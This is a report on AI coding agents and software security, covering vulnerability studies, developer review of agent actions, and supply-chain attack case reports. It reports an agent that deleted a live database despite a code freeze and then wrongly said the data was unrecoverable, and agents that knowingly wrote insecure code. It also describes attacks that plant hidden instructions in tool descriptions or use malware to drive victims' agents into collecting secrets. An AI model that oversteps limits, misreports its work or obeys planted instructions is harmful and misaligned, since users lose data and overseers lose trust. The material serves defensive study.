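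The tests suggest that agents are in one respect safer than the studies of invented names imply. Bagmar and Saraf also made a project that used Celery, a popular Python package for running background jobs, but didn't name it in the documentation. All seven models worked out the correct name from the code in every run. This was an easy case because Celery is well known and its import name matches its package name. Models are more likely to invent names when the task calls for something new or obscure, and neither study measured how often developers give agents such tasks.

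## What agents have changed in real repositories

Measured vulnerability rates are much lower when agents propose changes to public repositories in ordinary work than when they handle problems that researchers have prepared for controlled tests. In the largest comparison, agents chose a version with a known vulnerability for about one in 40 of the dependencies they added or updated. But when researchers audited finished web applications that agents had written almost alone, 91% had at least one vulnerability.

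### How researchers find agents' work

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. According to Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, the dataset's makers looked for an agent's account (such as `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`), a label added by the agent's platform, or a marker in the commit data.

The full dataset has 932,791 pull requests. Most security studies use a more detailed subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars. Codex opened 21,799 of them, Copilot 4,970, Devin (an agent users direct through chat or a web page) 4,827, Cursor 1,541 and Claude Code 459. These pull requests date from late 2024 to the summer of 2025, so the models behind them are now more than a year old. Half of the pull requests come from 22 repositories, and one repository has 8,913.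 Averages over this sample therefore largely reflect Codex and a few very busy projects.

AIDev leaves out private code, and its detailed part leaves out small projects. It also misses agents that leave no trace. If a developer runs an agent in a terminal and commits the result under their own name, the pull request may look like human work. Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026), in *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*, plan to count every account as human unless it is a known agent or bot. Any agent work miscounted as human would tend to make human and agent pull requests look more alike than they are.

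Looser signs of AI use can lead to human-written code being counted as AI-generated. Many repositories contain an instruction file for agents, but *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove an agent wrote any particular line. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that people and models often take turns writing the same code, so even a correct label on a commit can be wrong for some of its lines.

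### Which package versions agents chose

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, compared the 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 from people in the same dataset. They found 117,062 dependency additions, removals and updates in the changes to the manifests. They looked up each new version in a public database and counted only vulnerabilities disclosed before the pull request.

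| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these for which a fixed version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of these needing a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose a known-vulnerable version 1.5 times as often as people did, although a fixed version was usually available. Their choices were also harder to repair, because the fix required a new major version almost three times as often. Such an upgrade, for example from 5.x to 6.0, can break existing code. The agents may have been recalling old versions from their training data, but the figures don't show why they chose them.

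Agents introduced critical vulnerabilities at about the same rate as people, 7.7 versus 7.6 per 1,000 dependencies, based on severity counts from Singla and colleagues. The two groups differed in the less severe categories.

None of this shows that giving a task to an agent makes the result less secure, because nobody matched the agents' tasks to the humans'. Suppose the tennis club's developer handles every warning from `npm audit` and gives the agent all the new features. The developer will fix many vulnerabilities and the agent few, even if both would choose the same version for any given task. The agent may also have to pick an old version because the rest of the project needs it. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether the two groups faced the same tasks, and they offer the human figures only as context. The human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes and the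 agents' fewer than two, which suggests that the work did differ.

The counts include unmerged pull requests. They cover only packages named in a manifest, so they can't be compared with the much higher rate that Robinson and colleagues found for whole dependency networks.

### Pull requests that passed without comment

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 4,762 agent pull requests to popular Python projects that maintainers had merged or rejected without a single comment. Codex had opened 4,557 of them. The researchers scanned each project before and after the change with Semgrep, a static analysis tool. The number of security findings stayed the same in 98.53% of cases and changed in only about 70 pull requests.

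This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. About 60% of the pull requests didn't change the project's cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many paths a program can take, so many probably changed little of the program's logic. An unchanged total can also hide a new flaw if the same pull request removes an old one. For one type of weakness, 1.21% of merged Codex pull requests introduced a case and 1.10% fixed one. Hasan and colleagues found several such close matches and considered them coincidences, but some old problems may have moved within the code and counted as both fixed and new.

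### Pull requests about security

Agents added flaws more often when working on security itself. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched AIDev for security terms and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 675 pull requests. Semgrep reported at least one new problem in 104 of them (15.4%). This rate is ten times the share of silent pull requests that changed the total, but the two measures differ because Rabbi and colleagues counted any new finding, even if the same pull request also fixed something, and included languages other than Python.

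Inefficient regular expressions made up 36.2% of the 853 findings. Command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a shell command, made up 13.0%, and path traversal 10.3%. However, 289 of the 306 regular expression findings came from Copilot pull requests that maintainers rejected. In merged pull requests, the most common weakness was path traversal, which was also the flaw in the file server that developers had been copying since 2010.

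Maintainers merged 354 of the 675 pull requests (52.4%), rejected 219 and had not yet decided on the rest. Across the five agents combined, 14.4% of the merged pull requests had a new Semgrep finding, compared with 13.2% of the rejected ones, so maintainers mostly rejected pull requests for reasons other than the kind of flaw that Semgrep detects.

Siddiq and colleagues checked their matches by hand and kept 1,293 security-related pull requests. Maintainers had merged 61.5% of those that were no longer open, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. Much of that gap comes from the mix of agents rather than from extra caution about security. Codex opened most of the other pull requests, and maintainers merged about 86% of its work whether or not it concerned security. They merged 49.6% of Copilot's security-related pull requests and 55.5% of its others. Only Claude Code had a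 large gap, 58.6% against 73.6%, and it had fewer than 70 security-related pull requests.

### Lines by agents and lines by people

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of who wrote the code. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that logs an agent's work and attributes each committed line to a person or an agent. The data run to September 2026, so they include much newer models than AIDev does. In 41% of the sessions, agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, a way of working called vibe coding.

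Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for commits with both human and agent code and 0.12 for commits with only human code. This difference is in the same direction as the one for dependencies.

The denominator may explain part of the difference. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the human rate, so vibe-coded commits can have contributed at most about 6% of the added lines, even though they came from 41% of the sessions. The human-only commits must therefore have been very large on average. If they included many generated files or copied libraries, those would have added many lines but few new findings, making the human rate look low. The tasks were also unmatched, and nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit the findings. The volunteers were early users of a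 new tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own repository.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

Scanner findings may be false alarms, whereas a published vulnerability with a fix is usually a real flaw. The Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) at Georgia Tech traces such vulnerabilities back to the code that caused them. According to its description of Vibe Security Radar, the process works like this:

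1. The researchers take a public advisory and find the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. They use the project's history to find the earlier commit that added the faulty lines.
3. They check that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
4. A language model judges whether the commit really caused the vulnerability.

By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had listed 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities among 46,831 advisories from the previous eleven months. Forty-three of these were of high or critical severity. The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories. The AI-linked vulnerabilities amount to 0.17% of all the advisories, or about 0.7% of those with a traceable fix.

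Even 0.7% is probably far too low, because many AI tools leave no mark and developers can delete the marks that others leave. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the SSLab researcher Hanqing Zhao calls an earlier total of 74 a lower bound. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that seems to be largely vibe-coded. It had more than 300 security advisories, but the researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. If AI wrote the faulty code behind every advisory, this project alone would raise the total from 78 to more than 350. The method also makes tools that sign their commits look worse than tools that don't.

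The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Growth in AI-written code is one likely reason, but three months is a short period, and a few heavily examined projects, such as OpenClaw, can account for most of the count.

The raw number of CVE records is an even poorer guide, because AI can also invent vulnerabilities. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository were fictitious and still reached the US government's database. SSLab's count should exclude most fictitious records because it traces each vulnerability to a real fix.

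### Flaws in deployed applications

A personal booking site will rarely get a CVE record, however insecure it is. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, therefore looked for flaws themselves. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds applications from written descriptions, and kept 9,041 projects in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines. Of these, 984 were online web applications, and the researchers audited a random 200.

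Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined all 200 applications and produced 11,150 reports. After removing duplicates and invalid reports, two of the researchers reviewed each remaining case and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. They found at least one in 182 applications and rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. In 64% of the applications, users could see or do something that the application should have forbidden.

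More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a rule that the user had probably never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. Others began as temporary solutions. One application had a login function that, in simplified form, did this:

```js
app.post('/signin', async (req, res) => {
  const user = await findUser(req.body.email);
  // TODO: check the password
  logIn(user, res);
});
```

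The application worked correctly for honest visitors, but anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user because nobody went back to finish the login check before the application went online.

To see whether newer models would repeat such mistakes, Deng and colleagues recreated the situations behind 70 of the vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized model, reintroduced the same or a similar flaw in 25.7% of runs, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 26.2%. Asking Terra for production-ready code cut its rate to 11.0%. Giving it detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because it followed them more literally and used less judgment. Across all settings, 434 runs reintroduced a flaw, and in 90 of them the agent noted the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway.

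Deng and colleagues had no comparable group of applications written by people. Small sites that amateurs built by hand might be just as insecure, so the 91% doesn't show that AI was the reason these applications were insecure.

### Why these rates are lower than in tests

The hardest benchmarks of 2026 consist entirely of tasks that a developer once got wrong, while ordinary pull requests also correct spelling, add tests and move buttons. If one pull request in 20 were as hard as the benchmark tasks, and agents failed 70% of those, only 3.5% of all pull requests would contain a resulting flaw.

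Most changes are also small. The applications that Deng and colleagues audited had 0.41 confirmed vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a change of 100 lines would contain a vulnerability about 4% of the time. A low rate per change can still lead to an insecure program, because the average application had about 14,500 lines and so about six vulnerabilities.

People also discard much of what agents write before anyone can measure it. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, only 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in a commit. Discarding the rest must remove some flaws, but developers may mostly discard code that doesn't work or that they no longer want. Semgrep findings occur at similar rates in merged and rejected pull requests, which suggests that choosing which pull requests to merge does little for security.

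Most of the low rates come from Semgrep, which is good at finding dangerous function calls but much worse at detecting missing checks. If an agent omits a password check, the code may contain no suspicious pattern. Missing or faulty access checks were the largest group of vulnerabilities in the audit by Deng and colleagues, at 339 of 1,186. A scan that finds nothing new in a pull request is therefore weak evidence that the code lacks the flaws most common in the deployed applications.

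## How closely developers check code and commands

In the largest experiment on permission prompts, people approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time. About half of the developers in a 2026 survey said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, but these self-reports couldn't be verified. Developers also had to decide whether to trust code before agents existed, such as when they copied it from a forum.

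### Copying from a forum or reading the manual

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 people with Android experience, most of them students, an unfinished app and four programming tasks, such as storing a password or setting up an encrypted connection. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each task. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, and a third only two books. The fourth could use any website as well as the books. The researchers made sure every source contained a secure solution to every task, but they didn't mention security in the instructions.

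| Allowed sources | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 35 | 18 (51.4%) | 17 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (65.5%) | 10 |
| Books only | 37 | 27 (73.0%) | 10 |
| Official documentation only | 21 | 18 (85.7%) | 3 |

The Stack Overflow and official documentation groups were almost equal in size and produced the same number of secure, working solutions. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, but participants with only the documentation more often had nothing that worked, so a developer with a deadline is likely to prefer Stack Overflow.

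In 79% of the tasks, participants never mentioned security while thinking aloud. Those who could choose their sources often read the official documentation first, then pasted in a snippet, usually from Stack Overflow, as time ran out. The 14 professional programmers finished more tasks than the others, but their working solutions were about as likely to be secure. According to the original paper, *You Get Where You're Looking for*, only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened contained a secure snippet, so a careful reader would have had to reject most of them.

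### Two early experiments with AI assistants

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 33 participants could ask Codex, an early OpenAI model, for code, and 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. People with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often in four of five tasks. In the encryption task, 21% of their solutions were secure, compared with 43% in the other group. In a database task, 36% of their solutions allowed SQL injection, compared with 7% in the other group.

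The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When the researchers combined the five tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect of the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The participants' confidence was also a problem. On average, those with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure in every task than those without it did. People who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code. One participant received insecure code that worked except for a missing import, added the import, wrote tests that checked only whether the code worked, and submitted it when they passed.

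*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found much less cause for concern. The researchers gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, half of them with an assistant that suggested code as they typed. They then tested whether the assistant raised the number of severe flaws per line by more than 10%. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), although students with the assistant averaged fewer severe flaws per line.

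Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement:

- Sandoval and colleagues tested only C, and the one C task in the study by Perry and colleagues also showed no clear difference. Students working without help averaged about two severe flaws per function in C, so the assistant had little room to make things worse.
- The assistant in the C experiment offered short suggestions, and participants still wrote 60% of the finished code. Codex could answer a whole task at once, which made it easier to accept a complete insecure solution.
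- Participants in the C experiment had two weeks instead of two hours.

Both samples were also small, so the true effects may be closer together than the headlines suggest.

A similar flaw rate can still mean more flaws. The assistant helped students finish more of the program, so they submitted 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe flaws, while the other group submitted 139, with 290 severe flaws. Agents that write more code at an unchanged flaw rate would also produce more flaws.

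The students did not filter the AI's suggestions very well. In the assisted group, they wrote 60% of the lines themselves, and those lines contained 63% of the flaws. The suggestions they accepted therefore had about as many flaws per line as their own code.

The models in both experiments are long out of date, but people may still check code in much the same way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites two newer studies. In one, students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. In the other, an eye-tracking study, developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

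### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to study how people handle permission prompts. The testers worked with a coding agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the prompt for an ordinary command showed a clearly dangerous one instead. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

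Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Developers might also be more careful on their own machines than the testers, who had no files of their own to lose. The classifier has done worse in other tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

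People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40.3% of these seven, and those in a group with automated review approved 46.1%.

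A third group wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do. These participants approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that their rules left for them to decide. Because that figure excludes the actions the rules decided, it doesn't show that writing rules made people careless.

The refusal rates of about 60% and 14% probably differ so much partly because dangerous actions were more common in one study than in the other. Participants in Yan's simulation should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, in some cases after dozens of harmless ones. In this respect their test was closer to ordinary work, so the 14% rate is probably the better guide to long sessions.

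### How much is lost without code review

The value of code review depends on its catch rate, the share of flaws that reviewers find and get fixed. If the catch rate is *c*, a share of 1 − *c* gets through, and dropping review multiplies the number of flaws in the finished program by 1/(1 − *c*).

| Catch rate | Flaws that get through, out of 100 | Flaws without review, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
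| 13.6% | 86 | 1.2 times as many |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times as many |
| 69.9% | 30 | 3.3 times as many |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times as many |

The first rate comes from Anthropic's experiment with commands. The third is how often agents recognised vulnerabilities in their own code when Sun et al. asked them to look for bugs. Neither rate measures how often human reviewers catch flaws in code. The studies by Perry et al. and Sandoval et al. don't measure this either, because they counted flaws in finished programs and did not ask anyone to review a change with known flaws.

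Human code review could be better or worse than the command experiment suggests. A reviewer can take time, run the code and ask a colleague. But a change may have hundreds of lines, and a missing permission check is much harder to notice than a command that deletes a folder.

Scanners found flaws at similar rates in merged and rejected pull requests. This suggests that reviewers catch few flaws, but the rates leave out any that were fixed before merging at a reviewer's request.

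The C experiment also recorded how often people accepted suggestions with one flaw, in which a program might use memory that it had already released. The 24 assisted students whose finished programs had this flaw had accepted 53 of the 230 suggestions that contained it. They may have ignored most of the others because they kept typing, so the 77% they didn't accept doesn't measure how often they caught the flaw.

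A forecast should therefore try a wide range of catch rates, perhaps from 10% to 70%. If reviewers catch about 10% of flaws, accepting code without review adds little to the risk, because most flaws already get through. If they catch about 70%, projects that stop reviewing code will have about three times as many flaws.

### What developers say about their checking

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 52% said they carefully review most or all generated code. But 61% of these careful reviewers also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

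The 61% may sound worse than it is, because the question covered seven types of action and counted developers who approved even one of them without close review. For any single type, the share of all respondents who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can also be reasonable.

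The researchers recruited people through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 submissions and kept about a third:

1. They removed 122 that were incomplete, were duplicates, failed an attention check or had similar problems. Five of these identified themselves as bots or language models.
2. They removed another 251 because the respondents had taken less than 13 minutes to complete a survey designed for 20 to 30.
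3. They read 38 suspicious responses and removed seven. One contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

All 251 of the fast responses came from social media and referrals, and they made up about two thirds of the responses still left from those sources. The researchers set the time limit after noticing two clusters of completion times, so another team might have chosen a different limit. They may have removed some honest answers and kept some false ones. But the main results pointed in the same direction among the 79 Prolific respondents, and the time limit excluded none of them. The sample does not represent all developers, and most respondents live in the United States.

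Seventy percent of developers who knew about security incidents with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts.

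Half of respondents said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. More than half found large changes difficult to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only 20% kept or checked a log of the agent's actions, which would make it hard for many of them to find out later what they had approved.

Salerno and colleagues asked about permission prompts. They interviewed 18 developers and other software professionals, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the permission questions. In the survey, which allowed more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

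One interviewee worried about permissions at first but found the requests all similar and said "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. One interviewee mentioned installing dependencies when asked what deserved more attention.

These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment. If nearly half of the testers had read every prompt carefully, far more than 13.6% should have refused a clearly dangerous command. The discrepancy is probably partly because people overstate how carefully they read, and partly because the testers had little at stake and cared less than developers do on their own projects.

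### What the logs record

Click logs usually can't show what people read. Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article on auto mode. The articles don't explain the difference, which could come from safer requests, less careful users or a different method of counting.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They clearly consider some requests, although they may reject a plan just because they want a different feature or approach.

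The approval rate also excludes commands that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allows certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, lets the agent do almost anything, because the agent can write a program to do it. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

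Experienced users let the agent do more on its own. About 20% of new users' sessions run with full automatic approval, according to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. The share is more than 40% among experienced users, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026).

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving each step, they may be watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can work well if the agent is writing the wrong feature, but it is too late if a command deletes files or installs malware in a second. People who interrupt also aren't necessarily looking for security problems. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or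 is going in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky command.

Automatic approval may have increased even if individual users didn't become less careful. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some people may have needed a while to set it up the way they wanted, according to a passage from the study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who dislike working with agents may also have stopped using them before they became experienced users.

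### Habit or reasonable judgment?

People may approve nearly everything because of habituation, which means that they respond less to something the more often they see it. They may also do so because most requests are harmless and reading them all closely isn't worth the time. Showing fewer prompts or varying their appearance should help if habituation is the main problem. If people are instead making a reasonable judgment, they need a quicker way to tell which requests are risky.

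The approval rate alone isn't enough to determine how closely developers check prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a developer who checked every prompt carefully and refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%, which is higher than the rate in the logs.

Skipping the details can also make sense. If it takes ten seconds to read a prompt properly and one command in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would spend about 28 hours reading for each harmful command, which may not be worthwhile unless the damage would be severe. If one in 100 is harmful, it would take about 17 minutes, which is almost certainly worthwhile.

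Some survey answers fit the idea that developers use reasonable judgment about what to check closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. But in the study by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. One would expect the opposite if developers mainly adjusted their attention to the stakes.

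Anthropic's experiment is harder to explain as reasonable judgment, because a person who skims for risky requests should still notice a clearly dangerous one. The drop from 17% to 5% could reflect either habituation or reasonable judgment, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the people who saw it late may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

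Habituation during the session can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have already had a habit of approving commands, failed to understand this one, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

A better experiment would have developers work on projects they care about and ask them to approve a harmless imitation of a dangerous command. The researchers would randomly vary how many prompts came before it, how many of those were risky, and whether its prompt looked different from the earlier ones. They would also record how long each prompt stayed on the screen and ask developers afterwards what the command would have done. More refusals due to a new appearance alone would point to habituation. If refusals depended mostly on how many of the earlier requests had been risky, that would support the explanation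 that developers were judging reasonably. If developers read the command for a long time and still approved it, the problem would be that they didn't understand it.

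## Attacks and accidents involving coding agents: case reports

Since mid-2025, attackers have tampered with coding agents, imitated them, and used agents already installed on victims' machines to look for secrets. In the best-documented attack, ordinary malicious code that ran whether or not the victim had an agent stole nearly all of the secrets. Agents have also deleted databases and files with no attacker involved, and some owners never recovered all their data.

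### Amazon Q: an attacker changes the agent

Amazon Q Developer is an AWS coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. On 13 July 2025 an attacker added a malicious prompt to the extension's public repository, according to Johnivan's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (2025). The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that AWS shipped the prompt in version 1.84.0 on 17 July, that researchers reported the problem six days later, and that AWS released a clean version the next day.

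AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the extension's build system had broader rights than it should have had. The attacker used it to add the code, and the release process then included the change automatically. Narrower rights or a careful review before release would probably have stopped the attack.

The malicious code had a syntax error and did not run. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that AWS says no customers lost data. Only people who had installed the assistant were exposed. But an attacker who can change an editor extension can also make it delete files directly, so a similar attack could work on an extension that has nothing to do with AI.

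### Nx: malware uses the victim's agent

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript with about six million installs a week. In August 2025 attackers compromised it and used victims' own agents to search for secrets. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls this the first documented case of its kind. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, gives the developers' account, and the attack went roughly like this:

1. An automated check on pull requests in Nx's repository had a flaw that let outsiders run commands. The attackers used it to steal the token for publishing Nx on npm.
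2. On 26 August they published malicious versions, which stayed up for four hours by Nx's account and just over five by Kurmi's.
3. An install script collected passwords, keys and tokens and uploaded them to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.
4. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started it with permission prompts switched off and told it to list files that might contain secrets.
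5. Two days later the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

The first phase exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. Wiz counted over 6,700 private repositories made public in the second phase, while GitGuardian (2025) counted 10,767. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories containing them.

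The agents added little to the damage. GitGuardian found an agent on a third of the affected machines, and Wiz found one on about half. Of the 366 systems in GitGuardian's data where the malware tried to use an agent, only 95 produced the requested list of files. GitGuardian attributes much of this shortfall to refusals by the models, but Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of requests and that others failed because the user had run out of credit or the agent searched only Nx's own folder. In Wiz's sample, the 20,000 files stolen with the agents' help contained fewer than 100 different valid secrets, compared with more than 2,000 exposed by the attack as a whole.

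The low success rate is therefore only partly evidence that the models resisted. An attacker who avoided the practical problems might have more success with the same agents, though newer models might refuse more often.

A person without an agent would have lost nearly as much, because the install script stole the tokens by itself. Some victims may not have meant to install Nx that day. Nx's developers discovered that their editor extension, Nx Console, had automatically installed malicious versions of Nx, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

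The most important missing check was at publication, where one stolen token was enough to release new versions. Nx has since stopped using publishing tokens and now requires a person to approve each release.

### Packages and extensions that imitate agents

In February 2026, researchers described SANDWORM_MODE, a group of at least 19 malicious npm packages. Some were typosquats of ordinary tools, such as `suport-color` for `supports-color`, and others imitated Claude Code and the AI agent OpenClaw. The packages stole credentials and could spread the way Shai-Hulud did. Field Effect's *Typosquatting campaign targets npm, CI pipelines, and AI‑driven development* (2026) reports that on developers' machines the malware waited two to four days before becoming fully active, probably to outlast automated tests.

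The malware's new feature was a malicious tool server, a program that gives an agent extra abilities, such as searching a database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model reads a description of each tool to learn how to use it. Raj (2026) found in *SANDWORM_MODE* that the malware added its server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other agents. Hidden instructions in the tool descriptions told the model to collect keys and passwords without telling the user.

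This part of the attack may have been unfinished, because the server saved the collected secrets on the victim's disk and Raj found no code that sent them elsewhere. The rest of the malware stole credentials without an agent, so anyone who installed `suport-color` was at risk. But someone who didn't use agents would have had little reason to install an imitation of Claude Code.

npm and GitHub removed the packages after researchers reported them, but neither Raj nor Field Effect gives a number of victims. The missing check was at the registry, which let strangers publish under these names. A scanner run by Endor Labs, Raj's employer, flagged the packages two to five minutes after publication, so an automatic check before release might have caught them.

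Field Effect attributes the risk of installation to human error and automated build systems. Neither report, nor any other case in this section, describes an agent choosing one of the packages. In the staged tests, agents almost always noticed obvious misspellings, so packages like `suport-color` may endanger people more than agents. Public reports are a poor way to check this, because victims may not know whether they or their agent chose a package.

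In November 2026, an attacker published a similar imitation, a fake Claude Code extension, in the marketplace of the coding tool Cursor. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a tunnel for the attacker to connect through. The attempt may not have succeeded. The marketplace had evidently failed to check whether the extension was genuine, and only people who wanted an agent had a reason to install it.

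### Settings files that come with a project

A project that someone else has infected can also put an agent at risk. When attackers compromised four SAP packages in April 2026, their malware also wrote files directly into victims' GitHub repositories. According to Unit 42, these files included a settings file and a script for Claude Code, and a script in the folder for Visual Studio Code settings. Claude Code can run commands from its settings, so the attackers presumably wanted the malware to start when a colleague opened the project.

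The commits had the author name "claude" and a message about updating dependencies. A busy reviewer could easily mistake them for routine work by an agent. Forged author names could also distort studies that use those names to identify agents' work.

Unit 42 reports that the four packages together had about 570,000 downloads a week, but it does not report how many people opened an infected project. Developers without an agent could still have installed a compromised package, and the file for Visual Studio Code suggests that the attackers were also targeting them. Mandatory review of every change could have kept the files out of a repository if the reviewer recognised them.

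Before running anything in a project, editors and agents often ask whether the user trusts it. AWS found in June 2026 that this question was the main protection against a flaw in its Amazon Q plugins. Once the user had agreed to trust a malicious project, it could run commands automatically (AWS, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, 2026). People must usually answer before they have read the project's files, and most people in Anthropic's experiment approved even a clearly dangerous command. A single question about a whole project is therefore probably a weak check.

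Miasma, the malware in the Red Hat packages of June 2026, was related to the malware in the SAP attack. The attacker had taken over an employee's GitHub account and used it to get malicious code into the build process without review. Together the malicious versions averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, though Unit 42 doesn't say how many people they harmed. Judging by their names, three of the packages were tool servers for agents. But Unit 42 describes the settings files only in the April attack, and anyone who installed one of the Red Hat packages by hand would have been as exposed as an agent's user.

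### Accidents without an attacker

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a service that builds applications from written descriptions. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should not change anything, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

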